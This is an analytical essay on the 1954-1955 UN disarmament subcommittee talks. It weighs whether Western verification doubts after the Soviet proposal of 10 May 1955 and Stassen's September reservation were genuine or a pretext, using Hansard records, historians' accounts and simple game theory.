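# Were Western verification doubts in the 1955 disarmament talks genuine or a pretext?

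## The disarmament talks of 1954-1955

Between May 1954 and October 1955 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada negotiated in private over a treaty to cut their armed forces and abolish nuclear weapons. They met in a subcommittee of the United Nations Disarmament Commission (the Subcommittee). On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegation proposed a plan that adopted several terms the Western governments had been urging (the 10 May proposal). Eight days later the Subcommittee adjourned. After it reconvened, the US delegate, Harold Stassen, placed a reservation on every disarmament position his government had taken before that summer (the September reservation), and the year ended without a treaty. The Western governments cited verification, saying they knew of no inspection system good enough to show that a state had really given up its weapons. Politicians and historians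 have disputed ever since whether that was the real reason.

### The weapons and the armies

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the fissile materials in which a chain reaction can run fast enough to explode. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb. States make plutonium in reactors and enrich uranium in very large plants. To enforce a ban on nuclear weapons, inspectors therefore have to watch these sites so that no new material goes into weapons. They also have to find the material produced before inspections began, which is much harder.

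By 1955 inspectors would have had many nuclear weapons to find, most of them American. The United States held 2,422 warheads that year, by the count it later declassified, and outside estimates put the Soviet stock at about 200. The Soviet Union still had far fewer weapons, but it was catching up in the types it could build. It tested a hydrogen device in August 1953, only about nine months after the first American one, as Nogee (1960) pointed out in *The Diplomacy of Disarmament*. Britain had exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1952.

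The Soviet Union had the advantage in troop numbers, with about 5.76 million men under arms in 1955, according to a figure that its leader Nikita Khrushchev released in 1960. The United States had about 2.9 million. Western governments relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference, which explains much of what the delegations argued about. A treaty that abolished nuclear weapons first would have left the West without its main protection against the larger Soviet army. If troop cuts had come first, the Soviet Union would have had a smaller army for some time while the Americans still had their bombs. The order of the steps therefore mattered to both sides at least as much as the final goal, on which they claimed to agree.

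Germany complicated the talks. West Germany joined NATO, the Western military alliance, in early May 1955 and took its seat on the alliance's council on 9 May, one day before the Soviet delegation presented its plan. NATO intended to raise a West German army of 500,000 men. The Soviet Union had spent years trying to prevent this, and on 14 May it founded its own alliance, the Warsaw Pact.

### The Subcommittee and its delegates

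Eight years of negotiation in larger bodies had produced no agreement. The UN Atomic Energy Commission, set up in January 1946, reported in May 1948 that it had reached an impasse, and a parallel commission on conventional arms did no better. Talks broke down in 1950, when the Soviet Union walked out of both commissions and the Korean War began. In January 1952 the General Assembly merged the two into a single Disarmament Commission of twelve states, which also soon deadlocked. In November 1953 the Assembly suggested that the powers "principally involved" look for a solution in private. The Soviet Union abstained, which Nogee noted was the first time since 1946 that it had not voted against an Assembly resolution on disarmament.

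The Commission created the Subcommittee on 19 April 1954. It held five series of meetings, ending in 1957, of which three are relevant here: 13 May to 22 June 1954, 25 February to 18 May 1955 in London, and 29 August to 7 October 1955 in New York. The meetings were closed to the press and public, which left room for bargaining. But the delegates knew that the verbatim record would eventually be published, so each government also had a reason to look good in it.

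Anthony Nutting, a young Conservative minister at the Foreign Office, represented Britain, and Jules Moch, a Socialist and former interior minister, represented France. Canada sent David Johnson to London and Paul Martin to New York. Andrei Gromyko, later Soviet foreign minister for almost three decades, opened for the Soviet side in London, and Arkady Sobolev represented it in New York.

UN ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge, his deputy James Wadsworth, and Stassen each represented the United States at different times. President Dwight Eisenhower had appointed Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, as his special assistant for disarmament on 19 March 1955, during the London session, to rethink American policy from the ground up. According to the Eisenhower Library, Stassen's staff wrote the studies that became US disarmament policy once the National Security Council had concurred and the president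 had approved them. The post let Stassen reach the president without going through the State Department, whose secretary, John Foster Dulles, had his own views on negotiating with the Soviet Union.

Philip Noel-Baker, who is associated with the charge against the West, followed the Subcommittee from the House of Commons rather than as a delegate. He was a Labour MP, then in opposition, who had worked at the League of Nations and at its failed disarmament conference of the 1930s. On 28 March 1955 he was already asking Nutting whether the newest Soviet proposals gave some hope of agreement (Hansard, 1955). He published his account of the episode in *The Arms Race* in 1958 and won the Nobel Peace Prize the following year.

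### From the Anglo-French plan to 10 May

On 11 June 1954 Britain and France proposed a compromise to the Subcommittee. States would disarm in phases, and each step in nuclear disarmament would follow a cut in conventional forces (soldiers, tanks, ships and aircraft). The United States supported the plan, but the Soviet Union at first rejected it. For years it had demanded an immediate and unconditional ban on nuclear weapons before anything else.

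The Soviet position changed on 30 September 1954, when Andrei Vyshinsky, the chief Soviet delegate to the UN, told the General Assembly that his government would negotiate on the basis of the Anglo-French plan. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), an MIT study written under contract to the US government, dates the whole shift in Soviet arms policy from this speech. The Assembly then voted unanimously for further talks.

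The Soviet Union wavered on this change. On 18 February 1955, a week before the London session, the Soviet news agency TASS carried a statement again calling for the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks, and Gromyko opened the session by insisting that the delegates discuss this demand first. On 11 March he returned to the Anglo-French plan, and a week later he submitted a detailed Soviet version.

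Meanwhile the Western delegations were adding to the plan. On 8 March they submitted a timetable. They also wanted manpower ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. At 1955 strengths, these ceilings would have required the Soviet Union to cut more than four million men and the United States between 1.4 and 1.9 million. The Soviet delegation preferred that everyone cut by a third, which would have left its army about twice the size of the American one. On 19 April Nutting and Moch proposed a compromise on timing, under which the prohibition of nuclear weapons would begin once states had made 75 per cent of the agreed conventional cuts. The United States and Canada withheld approval until they saw the Soviet reply. Two days later all four Western governments presented a joint paper on inspection. Below, "the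 Anglo-French plan" means the June 1954 proposal together with these ceilings and this timing.

In March the US delegation told the Subcommittee that it had become hard to account fully for the nuclear material that states had already produced, and that no plan then in sight could completely guarantee the removal of every weapon. The Western governments still kept adding to their plan.

The Soviet Union replied on 10 May with a proposal that adopted the Western force ceilings, the Anglo-French timing for the nuclear ban and the Western idea of a single control organ. It added an early end to nuclear tests and a network of fixed inspection posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to guard against surprise attack. It also set a two-year timetable, required the closure of all overseas bases and left the punishment of violations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union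 had a veto. In a passage on control, the Soviet Union conceded that a state could make nuclear weapons in secret without international inspectors being able to stop it.

The first Western replies were warm. Moch called the move "historic" the day it was made and added that it looked "too good to be true". On 12 May Wadsworth said he was gratified that the Soviet Union had accepted Western concepts "in a large measure". Johnson spoke of a marked advance, and Nutting called it "an encouraging development and a significant advance".

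### Recess and summit

Also on 10 May, the Western governments invited the Soviet leaders to a summit, the first meeting of the heads of government since 1945. They then proposed to adjourn the Subcommittee until after it. The Soviet delegation objected, wanting the talks to continue and prepare for a disarmament agreement at the summit. The four Western members outvoted it, and the session closed on 18 May. Clemens and Griffiths think the apparent motive for the adjournment was that a summit might drastically change the terms of the discussion. They also suggest that the Soviet side may have timed its plan to improve the atmosphere for the summit.

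Little happened in public for two months. In the Commons Nutting welcomed the 10 May proposal as an important step forward, and on 6 July he said that the Western governments were studying it in detail. Suspicion had already set in well before Stassen's statement. Hansard records that on 6 July William Warbey, a Labour member, asked Nutting to deny press suggestions that the government had revised its policy now that an agreement was in prospect.

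The leaders met in Geneva on 18 July. Three days later Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, presented a shortened version of the 10 May proposal. He dropped the closure of overseas bases, the two-year timetable and the passage on secret manufacture. He also added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 men for smaller powers, which would have ruled out the planned West German army.

The Western leaders' only response to this text was that fixed posts were not enough to prevent a surprise attack, and they did not mention the positions their own delegates had argued for in the spring. Each made a new proposal instead. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, wanted a trial inspection zone in central Europe, and Edgar Faure of France wanted international supervision of military budgets. Eisenhower's proposal of 21 July, which the press named Open Skies, drew the most attention. The United States and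 the Soviet Union would give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph them from above. The plan was a measure against surprise attack and did not reduce arms, although Eisenhower described it as a first step towards inspection and disarmament.

### The September reservation

On 5 August, several weeks before the New York session, Stassen sent Dulles and Lodge identical letters with his ideas for the session, including an "inactive status" for earlier American positions. Lodge replied that he found the idea satisfactory, but he was not sure he knew what all those positions were, and he could not tell what would become of the British, French and Canadian positions alongside them (Lodge (1955), in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*).

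The Soviet government learned of it on 25 August, when Stassen invited Sergei Striganov, the Soviet chargé d'affaires, to the State Department and went through the American plans for the session. Stassen wanted inspection to come first, and he proposed panels of experts who would test inspection methods on real sites in the participating countries. He also said that the United States would consider its earlier positions in the UN and the Subcommittee "as reserved and inactive". The US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, August 25, 1955* (1955) records his explanation that "we would not withdraw and not reaffirm the positions". He gave two reasons, the need to study what inspection could do and the changing state of technology. Striganov and his colleague asked about the expert panels two or three times. The memorandum contains no question from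 them about the reserved positions.

The Subcommittee reconvened at UN headquarters on 29 August, and the next day the United States submitted an outline for carrying out Eisenhower's offer. On 6 September Stassen formally placed a "reservation" on all American "pre-Summit" disarmament positions, according to Clemens and Griffiths, who add that he and the other Western delegates called for more research into the same control difficulties that the Soviet government had raised on 10 May.

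In diplomatic practice, a reservation of this kind is weaker than a withdrawal, and the United States had not renounced the force ceilings or the eventual ban on nuclear weapons. But Soviet acceptance of either would not have produced an agreement, because the American government no longer stood behind its own offer. In another letter to Stassen at the end of the year, Lodge wrote that the reservation applied particularly to cuts in conventional arms, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, reductions in nuclear weapons and the staging of a disarmament plan. Those subjects made up most of what the Subcommittee had discussed since June 1954. The reservation was still in force when he wrote, and he wanted it lifted because he thought it was "clumsy" and was damaging the United States in the cold war.

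The rest of the New York session followed the American lead. The UN's catalogue entry for the Subcommittee's second report, *Letter dated 25 November 1955 from the Chairman of the Disarmament Commission* (1955), lists the papers in order. The last six, all from after the summit, came from the United States, France and Britain, and all dealt with inspection or the machinery of control. The session ended on 7 October. The foreign ministers discussed disarmament again in Geneva from 27 October to 16 November but failed to agree. On 16 December the General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to ask the Subcommittee to continue its work and to give priority to Eisenhower's aerial inspection and Bulganin's control posts, along with whatever disarmament measures could be adequately safeguarded. The seven votes against came from the Warsaw Pact states.

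### The dispute

Noel-Baker charges that the Western governments had a disarmament agreement within reach on 10 May 1955, on terms largely their own, and that they retreated from those terms because the Soviet Union had accepted them. On this view, their talk of verification hid an unwillingness to disarm. Harold Macmillan, the foreign secretary, gave Warbey the official answer on 30 November 1955. According to Hansard, he said that the West had always made its proposals conditional on an effective system of control, and that the Soviet government had not yet agreed to one. Some other defenders of the Western governments argue that by 1955 no inspector could have found a hidden stock of fissile material, so a ban on nuclear weapons would have depended on trusting the Soviet government, which few in the West did. Others doubt that an agreement was within reach, because the two sides were still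 far apart on inspectors' rights, Germany and overseas bases. When Gromyko raised the matter in the Disarmament Commission in 1956, a Western delegate denied the alleged "retreats from former positions" and accused the Soviet Union of two retreats of its own, according to the record published by the United Nations (1956).

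## What makes a verification doubt genuine or a pretext

Noel-Baker's charge and Macmillan's answer can both be right. The Soviet government may have accepted no effective system of control, and the Western governments may still not have wanted the treaty, because a government can refuse something it does not want and give a perfectly good reason. To judge the Western doubt about verification, we need to ask four separate questions about it:

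- Is it **true**? Could a state really have hidden enough weapons or fissile material to matter?
- Is it **sincere**? Did the officials who voiced it believe it?
- Is it **relevant**? Does it bear on the particular thing the government was refusing?
- Is it **decisive**? Would the government have accepted if someone had removed the doubt?

A verification doubt can be correct and sincerely held without being the reason a government refuses to disarm. Suppose a government has decided to keep its bombs because it fears a neighbour's larger army. Its scientists then report, correctly, that no inspector could find forty bombs hidden in a disused mine, and ministers cite the report when they refuse to disarm. The ministers believe the report, but they would have refused without it.

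Now suppose another government wants the treaty, but its scientists think inspectors would miss half of the neighbour's bombs, when in fact they would find nearly all of them. It also refuses to sign. Its doubt is mistaken but sincere, and the government would have signed if someone had corrected the error.

Whether a verification doubt is relevant depends on what the treaty covers. Worry about hidden bombs is a poor reason to refuse a limit on soldiers, who are much easier to count. But the Anglo-French plan combined troop cuts with a ban on nuclear weapons. A government that could not verify the ban therefore had a relevant objection to the whole plan, though a much weaker one to the troop cuts alone.

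### The perfect detector

Here, a pretext is a reason given for refusing that is not the decisive one, even if it is true. The test is whether the government would sign if both sides had a machine that found every hidden weapon and every gram of undeclared fissile material. Nothing else would change, including the treaty text, the rival and the armies. If the government would still refuse, its doubt was a pretext; otherwise the doubt was decisive.

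The machine has to reveal only weapons, because governments also dislike inspection for the other things inspectors might see. Nogee thought the Soviet Union was justified in fearing that Western inspectors would learn more from its closed society than Soviet inspectors would learn in the West. A government with that fear objects to how much inspectors would learn, even if it thinks inspection would work.

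A perfect detector also would not punish violations. Under the 10 May proposal the Soviet Union could have vetoed any penalty, so a Western government might have refused even with such a detector, because it expected to catch the Soviet Union cheating and then be unable to do much about it. If that government had complained only about detection, its complaint would count as a pretext, although its real worry was reasonable. So showing that a doubt was a pretext shows that better inspection would not have produced an agreement, but it doesn't show that the government was acting in bad faith about disarmament in general.

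### Mixed, divided and self-serving reasons

The test gives an odd result when a government has two reasons to refuse and either would be enough. Suppose it would refuse because it cannot find hidden bombs, and would also refuse because it wants bombs to offset a rival's larger army. If only one of these problems were solved, it would still refuse because of the other. Each reason therefore looks like a pretext, and the government seems to have refused for no reason.

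A further question is whether the government would still have refused if verification had been the only problem. If so, the doubt was a real barrier, but not the only one. The doubt is still a pretext in one important respect, because a government that mentions nothing else falsely implies that it would sign if inspection were better. This does not mean that officials invented the doubt or did not care about it.

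Doubts about verification are often mixed with political motives. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, lists three things that hampered the later talks on a nuclear test ban: technical uncertainty about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's desire to beat the other in public opinion. The list does not show which of the three would have been enough to stop a treaty.

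Officials in the same government can also disagree. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021), a dissertation based on American archives, reports that Eisenhower addressed something close to the detector question in February 1955. He told the National Security Council that if someone could show him a really foolproof system for abolishing nuclear weapons, he would agree to abolish them, even without cuts in conventional forces. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed negotiating at all and considered a continued arms race less risky. Dulles also feared cheating, but he wanted the United States to look willing to negotiate so that the Soviet Union would not win the contest for world opinion. On this evidence, the detector might have changed Eisenhower's position but probably not Radford's.

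In judging whether a doubt was genuine, it makes sense to consider everyone whose consent the treaty needed. In the United States this includes the Senate, which has to approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. A president might privately think inspection good enough and still refuse a treaty because he expects senators to disagree. The decisive doubt would then be one he didn't share.

Bowen argues that Eisenhower at first correctly saw the 10 May proposal as sincere, but that Dulles and Radford talked him out of this view. If an adviser who opposes a treaty raises verification doubts with a president who wants one, those doubts can be a pretext for the adviser and still decide the president's position.

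The hardest case to judge is an official who comes to believe a reason because it suits him. He dislikes the treaty, reads ten reports on inspection, finds the two gloomiest persuasive and forgets the others. If asked whether he would sign if he had a perfect detector, he would say yes and mean it. But once he had the detector, he would find another objection, such as that the timetable is too short. His doubt is sincere but still a pretext, so his own account of what would satisfy him is poor evidence of his motives. How he responds after an objection has been settled is better evidence.

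Long-standing distrust does not by itself make a verification doubt a pretext. Bowen finds that American officials judged the 10 May proposal largely by the picture of the Soviet leaders they already had. Dulles, for example, attributed the Soviet concessions to economic strain. This may have been a bad way to read evidence, but an official who expects cheating has a strong reason to want a way to detect it, and he might well sign once he had one. If he also thinks a rival under strain should be kept under pressure, however, better inspection would not persuade him to sign.

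### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock

Game theory can describe what the detector would change. Two governments each choose whether to disarm or arm, and each ranks the four possible results. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, sets out the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side most prefers to arm while the other disarms, followed by mutual disarmament, then mutual arming, and finally disarming while the other arms. Deadlock has the same ranking except that at least one side prefers mutual arming to mutual disarmament.

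The Deadlock scores below come from Stanford's *Other Dilemmas*, a teaching page that uses failed arms control as its example of the game. Swapping the middle two scores produces a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Result for one government | Prisoner's Dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| It arms, the rival disarms | 3 | 3 |
| Both disarm | 2 | 1 |
| Both arm | 1 | 2 |
| It disarms, the rival arms | 0 | 0 |

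If the governments choose once and cannot see each other's choice, both will arm in either game, because arming scores higher whatever the rival does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, each ends up with 1 when both could have had 2. They can avoid this if they face the same choice every year and each threatens to arm if the other does. Oye points out that the threat works only if each side can reliably tell whether the other has cheated, and can respond.

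The effect of verification is easy to calculate. Suppose a government values each year's score at a fraction $d$ of the year before, and that a cheat enjoys 3 a year for $k$ years until the rival finds out, after which both arm for good at 1 a year. Keeping the treaty is at least as good as cheating when

$$\frac{2}{1-d} \;\geq\; \frac{3(1-d^k) + d^k}{1-d}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad d^k \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

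With $d = 0.9$, a state gains overall from cheating if its rival takes seven years to discover it, but not if the rival discovers it within six. Better inspection shortens the time to discovery, $k$, so it can lead both sides to keep a treaty that neither could otherwise trust.

In Deadlock, inspection cannot bring about a treaty. The government gets 2 a year from an open arms race and 1 from mutual disarmament, so it will refuse to sign even if the detector exposes cheating instantly. One such government is enough to prevent agreement, however much the other wants it. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, puts the United States of 1955 in this position.

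The calculation assumes that the victim of cheating can recover, which may be false with nuclear weapons. Oye notes that a surprise attack can resemble a game played only once, because it changes everything that comes after. A state that hid fifty bombs while its rival destroyed its own might gain an advantage that no later rearmament could undo. A government in a true Prisoner's Dilemma could therefore have genuine doubts about verification and insist on very good inspection before it disarmed.

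This makes the two situations hard to tell apart from outside. As long as inspection is poor, both kinds of government refuse, and they can give the same reasons. Oye cites a warning from another political scientist, Harrison Wagner, that when we see conflict we should ask whether the two sides had any common interest before asking why they failed to realise it. That is a good starting point, but a government may be in Deadlock over one treaty and not over another. For example, it might want to keep its bombs and still be glad to stop testing new ones.

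### Offers made to be refused

According to Nogee, a government in Deadlock would negotiate mainly because of public opinion. After Hiroshima, and again after the hydrogen bomb tests, people everywhere wanted disarmament, so each side needed to appear to seek it and to put the responsibility for failure on the other. He called the result "gamesmanship", a word also in the subtitle of his 1962 book with John Spanier, *The Politics of Disarmament*.

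In Nogee's account, each side's plans combined widely popular proposals with at least one condition, the "joker", that the other side could not possibly accept. The other side had to reject the plan, and the proposer could then accuse it of opposing disarmament altogether. This also explains how the two sides could keep moving closer without agreeing, since whenever one of them discarded a joker that was no longer useful, it introduced another.

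Nogee's examples come from both sides. The Soviet demand for an immediate ban on atomic weapons included no workable control system. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, required the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over punishing violators. Nogee thought this was unnecessary, since the Western powers could have acted against a violator in self-defence. He also read the 10 May proposal's demand to close foreign bases as a joker, because it amounted to dissolving NATO. Bulganin's July version, which replaced this demand with a limit on smaller armies, fits the pattern but would also fit ordinary bargaining.

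An insincere offer is useful to the government that makes it only as long as the other side refuses. If the other side accepts, the government has to sign a treaty it does not want, admit that it did not mean the offer, or find a new objection. A new objection is usually the easiest choice, and inspection is a convenient subject because no inspection system is perfect, so a government can always ask for a better one.

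The test-ban talks of 1957 came close to a case of pretext. The Western governments had insisted that any halt to testing must come with controls. On 14 June the Soviet Union accepted an international commission with control posts on Soviet territory, which Nogee says immediately put the United States on the defensive. The United States accepted the proposal in principle, but in July and August it made a test ban conditional on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, with a separate system of control. This cut-off was much harder to arrange than a test ban, and Nogee calls it the joker in the American reply. Officials had also earlier given reasons for testing that were unrelated to verification, including the development of a "clean" bomb and better anti-missile missiles. Yet the United States formally dropped the cut-off condition early in 1959, so it was at least not a permanent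 excuse.

A state that rejects terms it once proposed may also have a fair reason. When the Soviet Union pressed for the old Western manpower ceiling in 1956, the United States rejected it and proposed a higher one of 2.5 million men. Stassen told the Subcommittee that the West had suggested the lower levels under conditions that the Soviet Union expressly did not accept, so it "has not moved to meet the United States in any real sense". His argument is fair if those conditions were part of the original offer, because the Soviet Union had then accepted only part of it, but it is much weaker if the West added them later.

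Nogee allowed that some jokers may have been bargaining points or the product of unsettled quarrels inside a government. He could show that they prevented agreement, but not that anyone designed them to. An offer is a sham only if its author would be sorry to see it accepted, so expecting a refusal is not enough to make it one. Nogee thought the Baruch Plan would have served American interests well if the Soviet Union had accepted it, although he doubted that Congress would have agreed to it.

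### Which evidence answers which question

Whether the doubt was correct depends on physics and production records, not on anyone's motives, so a historian can test it with measurements that nobody had in 1955. Those measurements are little help in judging whether officials were sincere, because officials could only go by what their own experts told them at the time.

The best evidence of whether the doubts were sincere is what officials told one another when they did not expect their words to be published. The Subcommittee's record is weaker evidence because the delegates spoke with later readers in mind. Spending on better inspection methods is also evidence, since a government that worries about inspection has a reason to pay people to improve it.

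We can judge whether a verification doubt was relevant without archival records. For each item the government refused, such as troop ceilings, the ban on nuclear weapons or the end of testing, we can ask whether a hidden nuclear stock would have made that item dangerous.

Whether the doubts were decisive is the hardest point to establish, because nobody had a perfect detector to offer. The most direct evidence would be internal discussion of whether a treaty was desirable if inspection worked, such as Eisenhower's remark in February 1955, although a promise about a system that does not exist is easy to make. A government's conduct can be better evidence, particularly whether it ever said what inspection would be enough and what it did when the other side conceded some of it.

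## Noel-Baker's charge, premise by premise

Noel-Baker's case rests on what the Western governments did before and after the Soviet Union made its concessions. He set it out in the opening part of *The Arms Race*, and it amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The Western governments proposed definite terms for disarmament.
2. The Soviet Union accepted those terms in substance on 10 May 1955.
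3. The Western governments then withdrew them.
4. They had known all along that inspectors would struggle to find hidden stocks, and had proposed to abolish nuclear weapons anyway.
5. Therefore the difficulty of finding hidden stocks was not their reason for withdrawing.

He judged the Western governments by their own words. In the book he quoted a paper that the United States submitted to the Disarmament Commission in April 1952, which set the goal that no state should be "in a condition of armed preparedness to start a war". He quoted it again in his Nobel lecture, *Peace and the Arms Race* (Noel-Baker, 1959). There he also expressed his general view of technical obstacles by quoting the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga: "Technical difficulties are political objections in uniform."

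But he made an exception for hidden stocks. He called them a new technical difficulty and imagined a disloyal government keeping 10 or 20 per cent of its bombs behind lead and concrete where nobody could ever find them. He accepted that the Western governments' doubt was true and relevant, and did not accuse them of inventing the problem, but he denied that the doubt was decisive.

### The Western offer

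Noel-Baker had asked the British government about the offer almost a year before the Soviet Union accepted any of it. On 28 June 1954 Selwyn Lloyd, minister of state at the Foreign Office, described the new Anglo-French plan to the Commons. In the first phase, states would establish a control organ and put its inspectors in position. In the second, they would make half of the agreed conventional cuts and stop manufacturing nuclear weapons. In the third, they would make the other half and eliminate their existing nuclear weapons.

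According to Hansard (1954), Noel-Baker then asked Lloyd whether he and his advisers were satisfied that abolition was technically practicable, and whether these were "firm proposals" that Britain would write into a treaty as soon as the Russians agreed. On the first question, Lloyd said only that the previous seven years had made a ban much harder to enforce than it would have been under the Baruch Plan. On the second, he said clearly that the government stood by its proposals and was willing to write them into any treaty the powers could agree on.

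That is good evidence for the first premise. The offer became more definite in the spring of 1955, when it gained force ceilings and a 75 per cent threshold for the nuclear ban. The main objection is that the offer was conditional, as Macmillan told Warbey on 30 November 1955.

The record supports him. In June 1954 Lloyd listed what control had to include. Inspectors needed enough power to detect evasions and stop them at once, and they had to be in position with their equipment when the cuts began. If a government defied them, enforcement had to be quick and free of any veto. Nutting attached the same general condition to the 75 per cent compromise, according to Hansard (1955), and Macmillan himself had insisted on a real control organ in a debate that March, when he was minister of defence. The Western condition therefore predated 10 May. This also strengthens Stassen's 1956 complaint that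 the Soviet Union had adopted the Western numbers without the terms attached to them, at least on inspection.

However, neither Lloyd nor Nutting said how good control had to be to count as effective. Lloyd came nearest to a standard when he replied to Cyril Osborne, a Conservative member, who recalled Ernest Bevin, the former foreign secretary, saying that disarmament could come at once if the Russians lifted their little finger. Lloyd answered that it depended on the size of the finger, since the Russians would have to give up enough sovereignty to let inspectors move freely in the Soviet Union. His answer covered where inspectors could go, but not how large a stock they could miss before the West would call the system a failure.

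The first premise is also weak because the Western powers did not make the whole offer jointly. The United Nations list of the Subcommittee's papers attributes the memorandum on reducing armed forces and the one on the timing of the nuclear ban to Britain and France alone. The United States and Canada put their names to the joint draft resolutions and to a joint paper on nuclear disarmament. Washington could therefore have said in May that two of the terms the Soviet Union had just accepted were not strictly American. Wadsworth instead spoke on 12 May of "the concepts which we have put forward", which makes it hard to argue that the United States regarded them as somebody else's.

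### What the Soviet Union accepted

The two sides already agreed on much before 10 May. Clemens and Griffiths find that under both the Western and the Soviet plans of March 1955, states would first freeze their forces and military spending and then reduce their armies in two stages. Nuclear weapons production would also stop at about the same point in both plans, at the end of the first stage in the Western plan and the start of the second in the Soviet one.

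The table compares the Western terms with the 10 May proposal. It follows Clemens and Griffiths's comparison of the UN documents, except for the Western terms on violations and tests, which come from Lloyd's answers in June 1954.

| Subject | Western terms by April 1955 | The 10 May proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force ceilings | 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China; 650,000 each for Britain and France | The same | Accepted |
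| Start of the nuclear ban | After 75 per cent of conventional cuts (an Anglo-French term) | The same | Accepted |
| Control organ | One organ, with powers that grow as disarmament proceeds | The same | Accepted in principle |
| Arrival of inspectors | In position before each stage begins | In position as each stage begins | Not accepted |
| Move to the next stage | When the control organ reports that it is ready; deadlines only tentative | On a fixed timetable of one year per stage | Not accepted |
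| Access | Any installation that inspectors need to see to do their work | Sites subject to control, within the limits of the inspectors' functions | Not accepted |
| Violations | Enforcement without a veto | Left to the Security Council, where the veto applies | Not accepted |
| Nuclear tests | No separate ban | End in the first stage, under an international commission | New Soviet term |
| Foreign bases | No provision | All closed in 1956 and 1957 | New Soviet term |
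| Political disputes | No provision | Early settlement of the main cold war issues, to make broad disarmament possible | New Soviet term |

The Soviet government had accepted the Western terms on how far to disarm and in what order, but it had accepted very little about inspection beyond the principle of a single organ.

The difference over access bears most directly on hidden weapons. Suppose a state declares ninety bombs, hands them over and keeps ten in the cellar of a grain warehouse. Under the Soviet wording, inspectors would have unrestricted access to the places the treaty put under control, which would not include the warehouse. Under the Western wording, they could demand to see the cellar if they thought their work required it. But this wider access would do little for them without a reason to suspect the warehouse, such as a tip from a defector or a gap in a reactor's records.

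The dispute over timing came from opposite fears, both reasonable. The Western governments did not want to begin a stage until inspectors could watch it, and they objected that disarmament would proceed automatically under the Soviet calendar. The Soviet side described the Western rule as a leftover from the Baruch Plan, presumably because a control organ with a Western majority could postpone the nuclear ban forever by reporting that it was not ready.

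Nutting described the Soviet move fairly to the Commons on 13 June, acknowledging that it adopted the Western ceilings, timing and single control organ. But he said it was "not clear" whether the organ would have enough power to guarantee that every state kept its word, and that only further discussion would show. When Clement Davies, the Liberal leader, asked whether the government would still insist on effective control, Nutting called this the nub of the whole question.

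Five months later Macmillan went further. He said in his prepared answer, in Hansard (1955), that the Soviet government had not yet agreed to "adequate measures of control", and the table supports this. Warbey then asked him what gap remained and why the two sides could not close it quickly. Macmillan replied that the Soviet government had "never accepted control" and had never directly proposed it. That was wrong, since the Soviet government had proposed fixed inspection posts and a control organ, and Nutting had said in June that it had proposed the control organ. Macmillan also avoided Warbey's first question, about which of the 10 May proposals Britain now accepted.

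The 10 May proposal supports Macmillan's position better than his own reply does. In its section on control, the Soviet government argued that states distrusted one another too much to let inspectors into the industries on which their security depended, and that an agreement claiming to allow this would create "a false sense of security". Bulganin told the Warsaw Pact conference the next day, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." Yet the proposal also called for the complete abolition of nuclear weapons within two years. Clemens and Griffiths call this an inner contradiction. They think the Soviet government hoped that settling political disputes and setting up the fixed posts would build enough trust either to permit full inspection or to make it unnecessary. A pamphlet that reprinted the proposal in New York, *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955),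 nonetheless had "Strict international control and inspection" on its cover.

The second premise is about half right. Noel-Baker could fairly say that the Soviet Union had accepted the Western disarmament terms, but not the Western terms as a whole, which had included control since June 1954. The public record doesn't show whether more bargaining would have closed the gap. The Soviet side dropped its demand on foreign bases at the July summit. By 1956 it had also stopped making political settlements a condition of large-scale disarmament, according to the Western delegate who answered Gromyko in the United Nations Disarmament Commission. The Soviet Union had added both conditions itself, and neither concerned control, so dropping them proves little about how far it would have moved on access. But the Western governments adjourned the Subcommittee eight days after the Soviet proposal. When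 it met again, France and Britain submitted papers on the control organ, its powers and the sites it should inspect, but the United States reserved its position on the disarmament terms that the organ was meant to supervise.

### The withdrawal

The third premise is the easiest to confirm for the United States, because the September reservation covered every position the country had held before the summit.

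Under the Western governments' own terms, disarmament could not move to a new stage until the control organ reported that it was ready. If Stassen doubted that inspection would work, he could have kept the American offer open and insisted on this clause and on full access. If the Soviet Union had agreed and inspection had then proved inadequate, the clause would have halted disarmament while the United States still had its bombs. A Soviet refusal would have shown everyone that the Soviet Union was the obstacle. Reserving every position made it impossible to find out whether it would agree. One defence of the reservation is that a state might hide part of its stock without the control organ noticing, so the organ might wrongly report that all was well. That is a serious defence, but it applies equally to the offer as it stood in April.

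Britain and France made no formal reservation of this kind, but Lloyd had said in 1954 that Britain would write its proposals into a treaty, and seventeen months later Macmillan would not say which of them it still accepted. The General Assembly debate of December 1955 also suggests that the Western governments had retreated from their spring positions. The Soviet Union tried to amend the Western resolution to record how far the two sides had converged on force levels, the timing of nuclear disarmament and the need for effective international control. The Western governments could easily have endorsed these points if they still held their spring positions, but the resolution that passed contained none of them. However, the Soviet amendments would also have given the leading role to Moscow's own plans of May and July, which the Western governments had reason to resist.

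The change in the force ceilings is more revealing, because inspectors can count soldiers far more easily than they can find bombs. In 1956 the United States proposed a ceiling of 2.5 million men, which would have required it to discharge about 400,000 of the 2.9 million it had in 1955. The old ceilings would have required it to discharge at least 1.4 million. According to a State Department record, the US delegation to the 1957 session was prepared to consider a second step to 2.1 million and hoped for further cuts later, "but not below 1.7 million". Even that minimum was higher than any ceiling the West had proposed for the United States in 1955.

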